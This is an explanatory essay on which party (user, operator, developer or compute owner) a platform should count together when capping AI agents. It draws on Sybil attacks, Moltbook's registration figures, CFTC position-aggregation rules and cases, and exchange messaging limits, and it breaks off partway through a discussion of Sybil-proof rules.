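# Whom to count together when limiting AI agents: user, operator, developer or compute owner

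## Limits on AI agents and whom they count

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as booking a table, making a payment or running code. Most current agents consist of a large language model and a harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The services that agents use are called platforms here. Many platforms set caps, which are limits on how much an agent may do. For example, a shop may cap how many items a buyer can reserve, and a cloud company may cap how many programs a customer can run at once.

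A cap needs a number and a rule about whom to count together. A booking platform that allows ten tables per customer must decide when two bookings belong to the same customer. The aggregation unit is the kind of party whose agents a platform counts together under one cap. Anyone who runs many agents and wants more than the cap allows has a reason to make those agents look unconnected. Futures regulators, who cap traders' positions, faced this problem long before AI, and they add up positions under common ownership or control. For AI agents, the main candidates for the unit are the user, the operator, the developer of the model and the owner of the computers.

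### Stock caps and rate caps

A stock cap limits what one unit may hold at a given moment, and a rate cap limits what it may do per period. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, applies both to customers who run agents on its machines. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a default stock cap of 1,000 agents per customer account. A customer who reaches it can delete an agent and create another. A second stock cap allows each account 5,000 active sessions (running instances of agents) in two large US regions and 2,500 elsewhere. The rate cap is 25 new sessions per second per account. A customer who opened sessions at that rate in one of the large regions and closed none would reach the session cap after 200 seconds.

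AWS says these limits are meant to keep the service stable and available for everyone, and customers can ask for higher ones. AWS counts by account, but most of the limits apply separately in each region, so a customer can by default have 3,000 agents across three regions. Counting each region separately does little harm if the aim is to protect that region's machines from overload, but it would defeat a cap meant to stop any one customer from taking too much of a scarce resource.

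### Why a cap per agent fails

The agent itself is the easiest unit to count, because the platform receives a login or key with each request and does not have to find out who is behind it. Limits per agent are also useful for containing the damage when an organisation's own agent malfunctions, since the organisation has no wish to evade them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), suggests hard limits for this purpose on how fast each agent acts, how much it consumes and how often it calls its tools.

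However, a party that wants more than the cap allows can get it by using more agents. If each agent may take *c*, a party with *m* agents may take *m* × *c*. If the platform lowers *c*, the party can raise *m*, since creating another agent costs almost nothing.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) formalizes the problem in its design for a knowledge base that many agents edit. Each new identity starts with the lowest voting weight, and the paper proves that an adversary with *m* identities gains influence at most in proportion to *m* times that weight. This limits the influence of each identity, but a single adversary can start thousands of agents with a script, so there is no useful limit on the adversary's total influence. Making new identities wait before they gain influence does little to stop a patient adversary. The paper therefore calls for measures outside the voting system, including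 a registration cost for each operator.

Security researchers call this manoeuvre, in which one party poses as many by using multiple identities, a Sybil attack. The name comes from *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper about peer-to-peer networks, where computers share storage or work without a central authority. Douceur distinguished an entity, the actual party at the other end of a connection, from an identity, the label under which that party appears. Other computers on the network see only identities. Douceur showed that without a trusted authority to match identities to entities, an unfamiliar entity can always present more than one identity, except under conditions that no large system could meet in practice.

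The argument is that the substitutes for such an authority are all inadequate. Suppose a platform makes every newcomer solve a computational puzzle within a time limit. A party with ρ times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can solve ρ puzzles in that time, and so can pass as ρ participants. If the puzzle is easy enough for one laptop, someone with 200 laptops can get 200 identities. This limit holds only if the platform tests everyone at the same time. If it admits newcomers one after another, a single laptop can solve one puzzle after another and collect any number of identities. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones does not help either, since a large enough group of false identities can vouch for any number of new ones.

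A commercial platform is better placed than a peer-to-peer network because it can require an outside authority, such as a bank or a company register, to vouch for identities. Douceur also counted implicit authorities, such as the bodies that allocate internet addresses, and warned that a system relying on one of them can lose its protection when the allocation rules change for unrelated reasons. A platform that chooses an aggregation unit is therefore also choosing whose records to trust.

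Inspecting agents one at a time will not expose the attack, because each agent can have a valid identity and the platform lacks the link between them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, lists among its threats a "Sybil swarm", in which one adversary directs several distinct, valid agent identities. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend tying each agent to a human principal in a way that lets others see when several agents belong to the same principal.

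### How many owners stood behind Moltbook

The number of AI agents on a site can far exceed the number of people who own them. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported its sale to Meta that March. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The cloud security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind them, or about 88 agents per owner.

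Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the firm's researchers, browsing the site as ordinary visitors, found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every browser. Moltbook had not switched on the setting that restricts what a key holder can read, so the key gave access to the whole database, including a table of agents and a table of owners. Wiz alerted Moltbook on 31 January, and Moltbook fixed the last of the security holes the next day. The researchers also found that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, because the site had no limit on registrations and no way to check that an "agent" was an AI.

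The distribution behind the average of 88 is very uneven. Gal Nagli, who heads threat exposure at Wiz, told the Associated Press that he had directed his own agent to register a million users (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). In an earlier post, cited in eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, he put the number at 500,000. If 500,000 of the 1.5 million agents were his, everyone else averaged about 59; if a million were, everyone else averaged about 29. He said that registering a million took minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). If Moltbook had allowed each agent one vote per post, Nagli could have cast a million votes on a single post without breaking the rule.

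Most of the registered agents were also idle. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that about 185,000, or roughly 12%, had ever posted or commented. Idle identities still matter for a cap, because their owner can start using them whenever the active ones reach the limit.

The figure of 17,000 is a count of accounts rather than people. People claim agents on Moltbook through accounts on X, the social network, and one person can have several. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 18,651 owner accounts and found that 31% had no followers and that 7% had handles of five letters followed by eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic account creation. Some of the accounts without followers surely belong to real newcomers. The paper also found that 31% of 22,020 early agents had names that fell into batches of three or more with a shared base name, the largest with 167 agents. *Looking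 for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) looked up 1,494 owner handles in August 2026 and found that 14% no longer led to a live account. The true number of people may therefore be lower than 17,000, and a cap per owner account would have been open to the same attack as a cap per agent, though the attack would have been somewhat harder.

### From the user to the machine

The four candidate units for a limit on AI agents are the user, the operator, the developer and the compute owner. When someone asks an assistant app to book a restaurant table, that person is the user, meaning the person or organisation whose task the agent carries out. The operator configures and runs agents for itself or for its customers. Here it is the company behind the app, which wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to booking tools and keeps it running. The developer is the organisation that trained the language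 model the agent uses to decide what to do next. The compute owner, often a cloud company, owns the data-centre machines that run all this software, and the operator who rents them is its tenant.

Reid and colleagues define a principal as the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, which fits the user and usually the operator. The developer and the compute owner are principals only in a wider sense, because they have some control over the agent. The cloud company can switch off the machine, and a developer that serves its model over the internet can refuse the operator's requests. A platform that wants to limit agents might reasonably count them by developer or by compute owner.

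One party can fill several roles. A retailer that runs agents to manage its own stock is both user and operator. OpenAI trains models and offers a managed service for deploying agents, so it can be both developer and operator. OpenClaw, the open-source software behind many Moltbook agents, runs on the user's own hardware, as Huamani notes, so its typical user is also the operator and compute owner. A technology company that uses its own model in its own data centre for its own work fills all four roles, so the choice of unit makes no difference for it.

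It can also be unclear who the operator is. Reid and colleagues describe suppliers that sell agents as a service and send engineers into the customer's organisation to fit the agent to its systems. The supplier and the customer then both configure the agent, so a platform that counts by operator has to decide which of them to treat as the operator.

### Three tests for a unit

The Moltbook numbers illustrate evasion, in which one principal exceeds the cap by getting the platform to count it as several. In practice, preventing this depends on how much money or effort each extra unit takes and whether the platform can detect the evasion. A cap on units that someone can create in a second with a script won't prevent evasion, however low it is.

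The opposite error, false aggregation, occurs when the platform counts unrelated principals as one and makes them share a single allowance. They may have nothing in common except the app or cloud company they chose. Measures against evasion tend to make this error more common, since the surest way to catch a party's hidden agents is to define the counted unit broadly, which also groups unrelated principals together.

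The unit used for counting must also work for agents that serve several principals. An agent that books one dinner for six friends acts for six users, and the platform must determine whether the booking uses up part of one friend's allowance or part of all six. A unit passes this test if it gives a definite answer that the friends cannot exploit, for example by counting each booking against whichever friend has allowance left.

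### A booking site with a cap of ten

In an invented example for comparing the units, a restaurant booking site lets each unit hold at most 10 tables at a time, which is a stock cap. A held table has a market value because its holder can resell it for $5.

Three parties want tables. Reseller R has one owner, who controls 5 companies and 200 agents and wants 2,000 tables to resell. Assistant company S has 3,000 unconnected customers, who each want one table. Ana wants 2 tables and runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on her own computer. R and S use the same developer's model and rent machines from the same cloud company.

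| Party | User | Operator | Developer | Compute owner | Tables wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R's owner | R's 5 companies | Same as for S | Same as for S | 2,000 |
| S | 3,000 customers | S | Same as for R | Same as for R | 3,000 |
| Ana | Ana | Ana | Publisher of the open-weight model | Ana | 2 |

If the site applies the cap to each agent, R's 200 agents may hold 10 tables each. R then gets 200 × 10 = 2,000 tables, which is everything R wanted and worth $10,000 on resale, without any agent breaking the rule. If the site cut the cap to one table per agent, R would need 1,800 more agents, which a script can create in minutes. Ana, if she runs a single agent, would have to give up one of her two tables or get around the cap as R does, by starting another agent.

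## How futures regulators decide whose positions count together

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a commodity, such as corn, at a set price on a later date. A speculative position limit caps how much of one commodity a single person may hold through such contracts at any one time. Congress authorized these limits because very large speculative positions can cause sudden price swings.

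The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, limits positions in 25 main contracts in farm products, metals and energy. A grain merchant that uses futures to offset price risks in its own business can get an exemption. A speculator who has reached the limit and wants more can trade under more names, as reseller R can on the booking site. CFTC Rule 150.4 is meant to prevent this by specifying whose positions count together.

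### Four grounds for adding positions together

CME Group's *Position Limits and Accountability Levels* (2025), a notice to traders on the company's four US exchanges, gives the wording of the rule's four grounds for counting positions together: control, ownership, agreement and identical strategies.

Under the control test, a person must count every position in any account whose trading they control, directly or indirectly, through a power of attorney or otherwise, no matter whose money is in it. An adviser who makes the trading decisions for fifty clients has one limit for all fifty accounts and the adviser's own.

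The ownership rule applies when a person holds 10% or more of an account, or of a company that has one. All of the account's positions then count against that person's limit, not just the person's share. If two investors each own half of a trading company, its positions count in full against both investors' limits, so the groups of accounts counted together can overlap.

Under the agreement ground, regulators count two or more people as a single person if they act on an express or implied understanding. This covers people who neither own nor control each other's accounts, such as two friends who split a position too large for either to hold alone. This ground is the hardest to prove because an implied understanding leaves no written record.

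Since 2016, the CFTC has also required anyone who holds or controls positions in more than one account or fund with substantially identical trading strategies to add those positions together. An investor who owns 9% of each of twenty funds that all trade alike, for example, has an interest equal to 1.8 times one fund's position without reaching 10% of any fund. *Recent CFTC Rule Changes*, by Daly and Preiserowicz, describes this requirement as an extension of control. Two strangers who happen to trade identically are still counted separately, since nobody holds or controls both accounts. The same would apply to two unconnected agents that behave alike because they run on the same model.

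If the booking site adopted Rule 150.4, control alone would be enough to count R's 200 agents together, because R's owner directs all of them. R could then hold 10 tables instead of 2,000, worth $50 on resale instead of $10,000. Ownership would lead to the same result with less evidence, because the site would only have to learn who owns the five companies, not who instructs the agents.

### Why the line is at 10%

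*Aggregation of Positions* (2016), which introduced the current rule, explains the CFTC's reason for the 10% threshold. The CFTC had generally found that someone with less than 10% of an account that another person trades does not control the trading, and cannot easily use such stakes to build a large position across many accounts. The figure dates from a 1979 policy statement, which drew on the experience of the CFTC's predecessor. It is a regulator's rule of thumb, and a platform that borrowed it would have no particular reason to expect 10% to be right for restaurant tables.

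Investors have long objected that a passive owner controls nothing. Someone who owns 15% of a grain company usually has no say in which futures it buys and may not know what it holds. Commenters asked the CFTC to exempt every passive stake, arguing that such owners were unlikely to end up with an unduly large position overall. The CFTC had conceded part of the objection in 1988, when it said it knew of cases in which someone owned more than 10% of several unrelated accounts and clearly had no control over them. It asked how it could deal with such cases and still keep a bright-line rule.

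The disagreement is largely about who bears the burden of proof. If ownership is enough to count positions together by default, the owner must show that the trading is independent; otherwise, the regulator must show that the owner controls it. Counting by ownership is much less work for the regulator, but it has the side effect of making it easier for a passive owner to coordinate with the company, because the owner must find out the company's positions in order to count them.

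The CFTC refused a general exemption for passive owners. Instead, it has added narrow exemptions over the years, often waiting to see how one worked before widening it.

### Exemptions for separate trading

The exemption for independent account controllers covers firms, such as fund operators, that hand their trading over to outside managers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the firm must authorize the manager to make all trading decisions for the exempted positions without day-to-day direction. The firm may keep only the minimum control needed to meet its duties to its clients and to supervise the manager diligently. The CFTC created the exemption in 1988 only for commodity pool operators, who run funds that trade futures. It extended the exemption to trading advisers in 1991 and to many other kinds of firm in 1999.

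Companies with a stake in another trading company can use the owned-entity exemption. FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by the futures industry's trade association, lists five conditions, which apply to both companies:

- Neither company knows of the other's trading decisions.
- They trade with separately developed, independent systems.
- They have written procedures, and enforce them, that keep each from seeing the other's trades. These include separate premises.
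- They do not share employees who control trading decisions.
- Their risk-management systems do not pass trades or strategies to the people who control the other's trading.

The owner is responsible for the owned company's conduct only to the extent that the owner knows or should know about it. Under the rule as written, the owner claims the exemption by filing a notice, which takes effect on submission. The CFTC can later ask for more information and withdraw the exemption if the owner does not meet the conditions. FIA reminds its members that knowingly making a false statement in an application to an exchange is a felony.

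Investors in funds have a separate exemption, since a limited partner with 12% of a fund normally has no part in its trading. The exemption has limits. Under a 2011 version of the rules, *Section 151.7* of the Code of Federal Regulations, an investor with 25% or more of a fund had to count the fund's positions if its operator was exempt from registration. A federal court struck down all the 2011 rules in 2012. Other exemptions cover certain brokers and underwriters, and cases where two companies would break the law by sharing the necessary information.

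The treatment of majority owners changed most. In 2013 the CFTC proposed two procedures for owners who wanted to keep a company's positions separate. An owner with between 10% and 50% would file a notice. An owner with more than 50% would have to apply and wait for a decision, for which the CFTC set itself no deadline. The applicant had to meet four conditions:

- The applicant's financial statements did not include the company's accounts, and accounting rules did not require them to.
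- The applicant did not control the company's trading, and both had effective procedures against coordination.
- Each of the applicant's representatives on the company's board attested to having no control over its trading.
- The company's positions were all hedges, or else its other positions came to no more than 20% of any limit.

The CFTC argued that majority ownership is a sign of control, and that someone with a majority stake in several companies could build up the kind of position that the limits exist to prevent. Many parent companies would have failed the accounting condition, since a parent normally has to include a majority-owned subsidiary in its accounts. The CFTC then modified the plan, as Foley and Brady report in *CFTC Modifies Position Limit Aggregation Proposal*. The agency's supplemental notice, also called *Aggregation of Positions* (2015), dropped the separate procedure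 for majority owners, and the 2016 rule did the same. A majority owner can now use the same notice, under the same conditions, as an owner with 10%.

This moved the test from how much of a company someone owns to how the two companies operate. That is fairer to a parent company that leaves its subsidiary alone, but it makes the regulator rely on a separation between the companies that it cannot see from outside. R's owner could not honestly claim the exemption, because one person directs all five companies, but the booking site would have trouble telling an honest notice from a false one.

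### The staff letter of 2025

In practice, companies do not file these notices. Since the rule took effect in February 2017, CFTC staff have issued a series of no-action letters, in which they undertake not to recommend enforcement against traders who depart from a rule in specified ways. The current one is Letter 25-21 of 18 July 2025. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) lists what it eases:

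- A company that meets the conditions for an exemption need not file a notice unless the CFTC or an exchange asks for one. It then has five business days.
- The notice need only cover the accounts or positions named in the request.
- Certain conditions for keeping an owned company separate apply only to derivatives trading, and not to the rest of the business.
- Firms can use the exemption for independent account controllers even if the firm or the controller is not registered, subject to some conditions.
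- Traders need not add up positions with substantially identical strategies unless they are wilfully evading the limits.

The last of these fits poorly with the rest of the system because it depends on intent. Exceeding a position limit is a strict liability offence, according to CME Group's notice, so a trader's intent doesn't affect whether there was a violation. Under the letter, however, identical strategies count together only if the trader's purpose was evasion. An investor with small stakes in twenty similar funds can ignore the fourth ground unless the CFTC can show that purpose.

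Earlier letters had expiry dates, so staff had to renew the relief in 2019 and 2022. In *No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2025), the industry groups FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG asked for longer-lasting relief. They argued that traders had relied on the relief for nearly eight years, and that filing notices on request let CFTC staff concentrate on the corporate relationships that matter for surveillance. They also pointed out that the limits had expanded in 2022 and 2023 to energy, metals and some swaps, so more companies would have to file without the relief. Staff agreed, and Letter 25-21 will stay in force until the CFTC changes the rule.

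By spring 2026 the CFTC had not written the relief into Rule 150.4, although FIA's presentation that March reported that the association had asked it to. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026), the CFTC confirmed that traders were not submitting the reports described in the rule and called its own paperwork estimates "hypothetical". CME Group still requires filings from companies that want their positions counted separately under its own limits.

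Requiring filings only on request greatly reduces paperwork, but the regulator has to suspect a connection before it can ask about one. The CFTC can usually spot possible connections because brokers and exchanges report large positions, and brokers have to identify who controls the accounts. A platform without such reports would not know whom to ask.

### The Hunts and the soybean limit

In 1977 no person could hold more than 3 million bushels of soybeans in futures. The CFTC sued two brothers, Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, together with five of their children and a family-controlled company. On 14 April that year the eight together held contracts for more than 23 million bushels, which was nearly eight times the limit for one person but less than the 24 million that eight unconnected traders could have held.

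The federal appeals court opinion in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt* (Swygert, 1979) describes how the position grew. By August 1976 each brother was at the limit. They reached 3 million bushels each of the March 1977 contract through purchases almost identical in date, size and timing. Over the next six weeks they made eight more transactions on the same days, through the same broker, at nearly the same prices. An employee of their energy company prepared statements of the brothers' combined holdings and profits.

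With both brothers at the limit, the buying moved to their children. Nelson Bunker Hunt ordered 750,000 bushels in his son's name in late February 1977, and another 750,000 in early March to divide among accounts he had opened for his three daughters. The children did not have enough money in their bank accounts, so their father transferred it to them without charging interest. The children had not opened the trading accounts, placed the first orders or arranged the financing. Their positions then appeared in the combined report sent to their father. William Herbert Hunt's son Douglas also began buying, both personally and through the company, partly with his father's money.

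The appeals court held that the positions had to be counted together, and that the CFTC did not have to prove that the Hunts intended to exceed the limit or to move the price. The trial judge had found a violation but refused to order any remedy. The appeals court ruled that he should have granted an injunction against future violations. It also decided that a court could make the Hunts give up profits from the excess positions, but sent that question back to the trial judge because it was unclear how to calculate those profits or who should receive them.

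One of the three judges, Howard Markey, accepted the finding of a violation but called the evidence of an understanding "feeble". He noted that the Hunts had reported all their trades themselves, that some of the children sold when their fathers bought, and that the family held less than 2% of all soybean contracts. He also pointed out that the combined reports were one of the main grounds for treating the family as a unit, yet the family could hardly stay within a joint limit of 3 million bushels without them. A business that runs many AI agents under a single cap likewise needs a shared tally to comply, so a shared tally cannot by itself be evidence of evasion. The money and the orders are much better evidence against the Hunts.

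### The Bielfeldts and the corn limit

In the second case, a group of traders had much in common but still counted separately. Gary Bielfeldt ran a small futures brokerage in Peoria, Illinois. In the summer of 1993, floods damaged crops in parts of the Midwest, and he became convinced that official forecasts of the corn harvest were too high. By 1 October, his own accounts and the customer accounts he managed held one contract less than the overall limit of 15 million bushels.

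He then told his family, friends and clients about the opportunity. His wife Carlotta opened accounts in which she, and not he, was to make the decisions. So did seven others:

- his daughters Linda and Karen, both professional traders;
- James Bielenberg, a friend who had travelled with him to inspect the fields;
- Steven Beier, who managed the firm's Chicago office;
- Robert Klaus, a friend and client;
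- Edward Sutkowski, his lawyer;
- Eugene Black, an Iowa farmer who also ran a grain elevator.

Some of them already had corn in accounts that Bielfeldt managed for them. He sold that corn, which made room under his own limit, and bought more for other customers. When the official forecast fell sharply in November, Carlotta Bielfeldt made over $4.3 million. The daughters, the three friends and Sutkowski together made over $4.5 million.

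The CFTC's enforcement division wanted to add all eight people's positions to Bielfeldt's, arguing that he controlled his wife's trading and had at least an implied agreement with the others. In 1999 an administrative judge agreed only about the wife, and fined Bielfeldt and his firm $100,000 each. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2004 (*In the Matter of Gary K. Bielfeldt*), added none of the accounts to his, and dismissed the case.

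They accepted that the group had family, social or business ties, similar trading patterns and the same broker, but they found no evidence about the mechanics of trading. Two earlier cases had such evidence. In one, three traders had moved cash and securities between their accounts and divided at least 56 block trades among themselves. In the other, a man who earned $14,000 a year had traded to the limit with more than $1.25 million in unsecured funds from his father-in-law. Bielfeldt's daughters and associates were experienced and used their own money, apart from a $30,000 loan to Black that he repaid with interest. A defence expert also showed that their positions differed in size, delivery month and how quickly they built them up.

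The judge had applied to Carlotta Bielfeldt a test from cases about brokers who trade excessively to earn commissions, which gives weight to how far the customer trusts the broker. The commissioners rejected that test here because trusting someone's advice is different from letting them decide. She had her own fortune, had consulted several sources, had started with options against her husband's advice, and sold in November while he kept trading. The enforcement division had objected that she could not explain basic terms or her own strategy, but the commissioners thought she could weigh advice.

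The commissioners also worried that if a customer's lesser expertise were enough to show control, a broker would have to add together the positions of every customer who was not a professional trader. That would be false aggregation on a large scale. But under the stricter standard, a trader who has reached the limit can persuade wealthy friends to buy the same thing, and their purchases may push up the price just as his own would have.

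### How far the analogy goes

A booking site could look for similar evidence among AI agents, such as whether they pay with the same card, take orders from the same script or were all started by the same person. On that evidence, R's agents resemble the accounts of Hunt's daughters, which their father opened, funded and directed. R's agents could not use Carlotta Bielfeldt's defence, because they have no money of their own and seek a table only because R wants one.

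The 3,000 customers of assistant company S look more like Bielfeldt's circle. They use the same firm and may well make similar bookings, but each customer wants a table and pays for it. Under the reasoning in *Bielfeldt*, it would be a mistake to add their bookings together unless S chose the bookings itself, like an adviser who trades for many clients.

The analogy is weaker for finding the connections, because futures traders deal through brokers who know their customers, while the booking site may know nothing about an agent except its login. In 1993 a broker had to report every account with 750,000 bushels of corn or more and name whoever controlled it, and the traders had to file forms of their own. Both the exchange and the CFTC noticed within weeks that several large corn traders had appeared at one small firm. The CFTC has since proposed that exchanges also collect the employer and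 occupation of people who trade on prediction markets, according to Breen's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*.

Futures accounts are also few and long-lived, and someone has to fund them. Investigators could interview every member of Bielfeldt's circle and go through years of their finances, but a final decision on nine people still came about eleven years after the trades. R can replace its agents in minutes and pays nothing to hold a table. A platform could investigate a few large cases this way, but for everyday use it needs a rule closer to the 10% line, which it can check from records and which requires the other side to prove independence.

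Finally, traders who break the limits face penalties that are hard to escape. FIA reports that the CFTC fined one commodity firm $1.5 million in September 2024, and that in the same month the exchange operator ICE fined a trading firm $450,000 and made it give up $5 million in profits. A retail trader who had made no profit from exceeding a limit still paid $20,000. These penalties are part of why the CFTC can let companies decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. A booking site can cancel R's tables and close its accounts, but that does little to deter R if it can open new accounts under other names.

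## Matching the unit to what the limit protects

Futures exchanges add up positions by owner or controller because a large position can move prices no matter how many accounts hold it. When the same exchanges limit message traffic, they count by connection or member firm. The two limits guard against different harms, so anyone designing a cap for AI agents should identify the harm before choosing the unit. Most caps on agents serve one of four purposes: protecting servers, sharing scarce goods, preventing manipulation of votes and reputations, or preventing many agents from taking the same action at once.

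### Protecting servers from overload

A server slows down when too many requests arrive together, whether they come from one customer or fifty. CME Group's *Messaging Controls* sets out limits on iLink, the system through which trading firms send orders to the company's exchanges. CME counts messages per session (a single logged-in connection) over a three-second window. If a session sends more than 500 new orders per second, CME rejects further ones until the rate falls. Above 750 per second, it ends the session. The limits are meant to keep heavy traffic from slowing the market for everyone and to contain malfunctioning trading systems. A malfunctioning program floods the connection it is using, so the connection is a sensible place to stop it.

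A firm can get a higher total rate by opening more sessions. CME Group's *iLink Session ID Policy and Operational Guidelines* (2019) sets a charge of $250 for each new session of the faster type, plus $1,000 for every month in which it handles too few trades. It also ties the number of these sessions a firm may have to how much the firm trades. Splitting traffic across sessions does little harm here, because the firm pays for each connection and CME decides how many its computers can carry.

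EU law sets the unit one level higher. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second, to prevent disorderly trading and breaches of capacity limits. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a member is the operator, who runs the software that sends the requests and can fix it. Counting unrelated parties together does little harm for this purpose, since a rejected request can usually go through a few seconds later. CME lets several firms share one session and its message limit, and some accept this because it saves money.

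CME counts more broadly when it wants to limit wasteful traffic over a whole day. CME Group's *Messaging Efficiency Program* (2025) compares each firm's messages with its trades and charges $1,000 per day for each product group in which the ratio is too high. Firms that send 50,000 messages or fewer a day in a product group are exempt. A firm that sent 200,000 could try to qualify by dividing them among four firm identifiers, but CME may combine the identifiers when one customer trades under several. CME has separate thresholds for extreme traffic. In 2021 these were 1 million messages a day per session and 10 million per firm, according to FX News Group's *CME Group to expand Globex Excessive Messaging Threshold*. A firm that spreads its messages over many sessions can stay under the session threshold, but all of them still count toward the firm threshold.

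### Sharing scarce goods

Whether a booking site shares out restaurant tables fairly depends on who ends up with them, regardless of how many connections or accounts the bookings passed through.

Briscoe (2007) made this argument about internet capacity in *Flow Rate Fairness*. Network engineers had long tried to give equal speed to each flow, a single transfer of data between two programs. Briscoe compared this to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets. Users can gain by opening more flows and keeping them open longer. They can also cooperate. If three pairs of computers relay parts of one another's transfers, their three flows appear as nine. Counting by internet address doesn't solve the problem, partly because hundreds of accounts may share one address. Briscoe concluded that fairness only has meaning between people, companies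 and other entities with real-world identities.

Briscoe also pointed out that fairness must account for history. If a refugee camp divides each loaf equally among whoever is in the queue, a person who joins every queue gets far more than the others. A stock cap has the same weakness, because a reseller who sells ten tables can immediately hold ten more. A booking site that cares about shares over time therefore needs a rate cap as well.

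For scarce goods, then, the right unit is the user, or more precisely the beneficial owner, meaning the person who ultimately profits from an account, regardless of whose name is on it. The futures ownership rule follows the same logic.

Briscoe proposed limiting the congestion that each customer causes, measured by how much of the customer's data the network drops or marks because its links are full. Dividing a transfer into ten flows does not reduce the congestion it causes, so customers gain nothing by splitting their transfers, and the internet provider already has an account for each customer. A platform could protect its servers in a similar way by charging for requests at busy times. Applying the same idea to restaurant tables, however, would mean selling them to whoever pays most. Briscoe accepted the principle that "you get what you pay for", but a site that caps bookings has usually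 rejected it.

### Keeping votes and reputations honest

In a vote, the harm is that one party can act as many voters. If the votes are supposed to represent people, the unit should be the individual user, and each user should get one vote regardless of who owns or operates the agents.

Some votes are instead meant to pool independent judgements, as when agents check facts for a shared knowledge base. One vote per user is not enough in that case. *Deliberative Curation* notes that agents running on the same model are not independent judges because their errors are correlated. A thousand honest users whose agents share a model may contribute much less than a thousand separate opinions, so the platform has a reason to count by developer too.

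Reputation adds another problem, which is that a party may want to get rid of an identity. A ban has little effect if the agent's owner can register another agent, and many agents do not remember being punished, so the platform has to enforce the ban itself. The record should belong to something that is more trouble to replace than a clean reputation is worth. That may be the user or the operator, but it is very unlikely to be the agent.

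### Preventing simultaneous moves

Many agents can cause trouble by doing the same thing at the same moment, even if each has a different, honest owner. Suppose company S provides assistants to 3,000 customers, and all their agents try to book at one restaurant at 9 a.m. Each customer wants a single table, so a cap of ten per user has no effect. The booking site would have to count by whatever makes the agents act together. That suggests counting by developer if they behave alike because they share a model, or by operator if S's software starts them all at nine.

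Stock and futures markets partly avoid choosing whom to count together. The European Commission's regulation requires trading venues to monitor orders in total as well as by member, and to have mechanisms that automatically halt or constrain trading in volatile conditions. A halt applies to everyone, so nobody can escape it by splitting up their trading, but it also stops people who had no part in the problem.

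A narrower measure extends a safeguard from one connection to related ones. FX News Group's *CME Group to introduce new MQP Session Linking functionality* describes a CME plan for 2026 to let a firm link its sessions, so that a protection triggered in one cancels the firm's outstanding quotes in all of them. A platform could likewise pause all of an operator's agents when one malfunctions, since the others may soon make the same mistake.

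### When splitting pays

Whether a party will evade a cap depends on what another identity is worth to it. Suppose each identity may hold *c* items, each item is worth *v* to the holder, and one more identity costs *k*. As long as the party wants at least *c* more items, splitting pays if

*c* × *v* > *k*.

If the party wants fewer than *c* more, the last identity is worth correspondingly less. On the booking site, *c* is 10 and *v* is $5, so an extra identity is worth $50.

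Reseller R needs 200 identities to hold 2,000 tables. Suppose the first is free and the other 199 cost $1 each. R then spends $199 to raise the value of its tables from $50 to $10,000. At $40 each, R spends $7,960 and still makes $1,990 more than it would with one identity. At $60 each, R would lose $10 on every extra identity, so it stops at one. Raising the cost of an identity therefore barely reduces evasion until the cost passes $50, when evasion ends. In practice the change would be more gradual, because the resale price would probably fall as R put more tables on the market.

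Once identities have a real cost, lowering the cap also helps. With a cap of two tables, an extra identity is worth $10 instead of $50, so a much smaller cost would deter R. Ana can still book both her tables. A platform should therefore set the cap no higher than most honest users need.

The cost *k* includes the time and effort of passing checks as well as any fee. Detection has a similar effect. If the site finds half of R's extra identities and cancels their tables before R can sell them, an extra identity is worth $25 on average.

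The site cannot tell R's second identity from a new customer's first, so honest customers have to pay too. A $60 fee would be six times the resale value of Ana's two tables. A one-off fee may also be too low if identities last. If R can sell its tables and refill its allowance every week, each identity earns $50 a week, and R recovers even a $250 fee in five weeks.

### Measuring false aggregation

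A platform can measure false aggregation by the legitimate demand that it refuses because strangers share a cap. A principal's demand counts as legitimate up to the amount that a separate cap would have allowed. If principal *i* wants *d<sub>i</sub>* items, the measure for a group of unrelated principals is

false aggregation = Σ min(*d<sub>i</sub>*, *c*) − min(*c*, Σ *d<sub>i</sub>*).

The first term is what they could hold separately, and the second is what they can hold together.

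Suppose two strangers want 3 and 4 tables. Their total of 7 is within the cap of 10, so sharing the cap does no harm. If they want 3 and 50, they could hold 3 + 10 = 13 tables when counted separately but only 10 when counted together, so false aggregation is 3. The other 40 tables do not count, because they would exceed the second stranger's own cap anyway. If the site counted S's 3,000 customers as one unit, they could hold 10 tables instead of 3,000, and false aggregation would be 2,990.

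The measure shows how much is lost but not who loses it. In the case of 3 and 50, the larger customer may book first and take all ten tables, leaving the other with none. Someone could do this deliberately to block a competitor in the same unit.

### Rules that make splitting pointless

Because it is hard to know who is behind an identity, economists and computer scientists have looked for rules under which no one gains by splitting into several identities.

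Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, starts from a function π that maps each identity to the principal who owns it. A platform does not know π, so an aggregation unit is in effect a guess at it. Evasion and false aggregation are the two ways the guess can be wrong. Because π assigns each identity to exactly one principal, it does not fit an agent that acts for several people.

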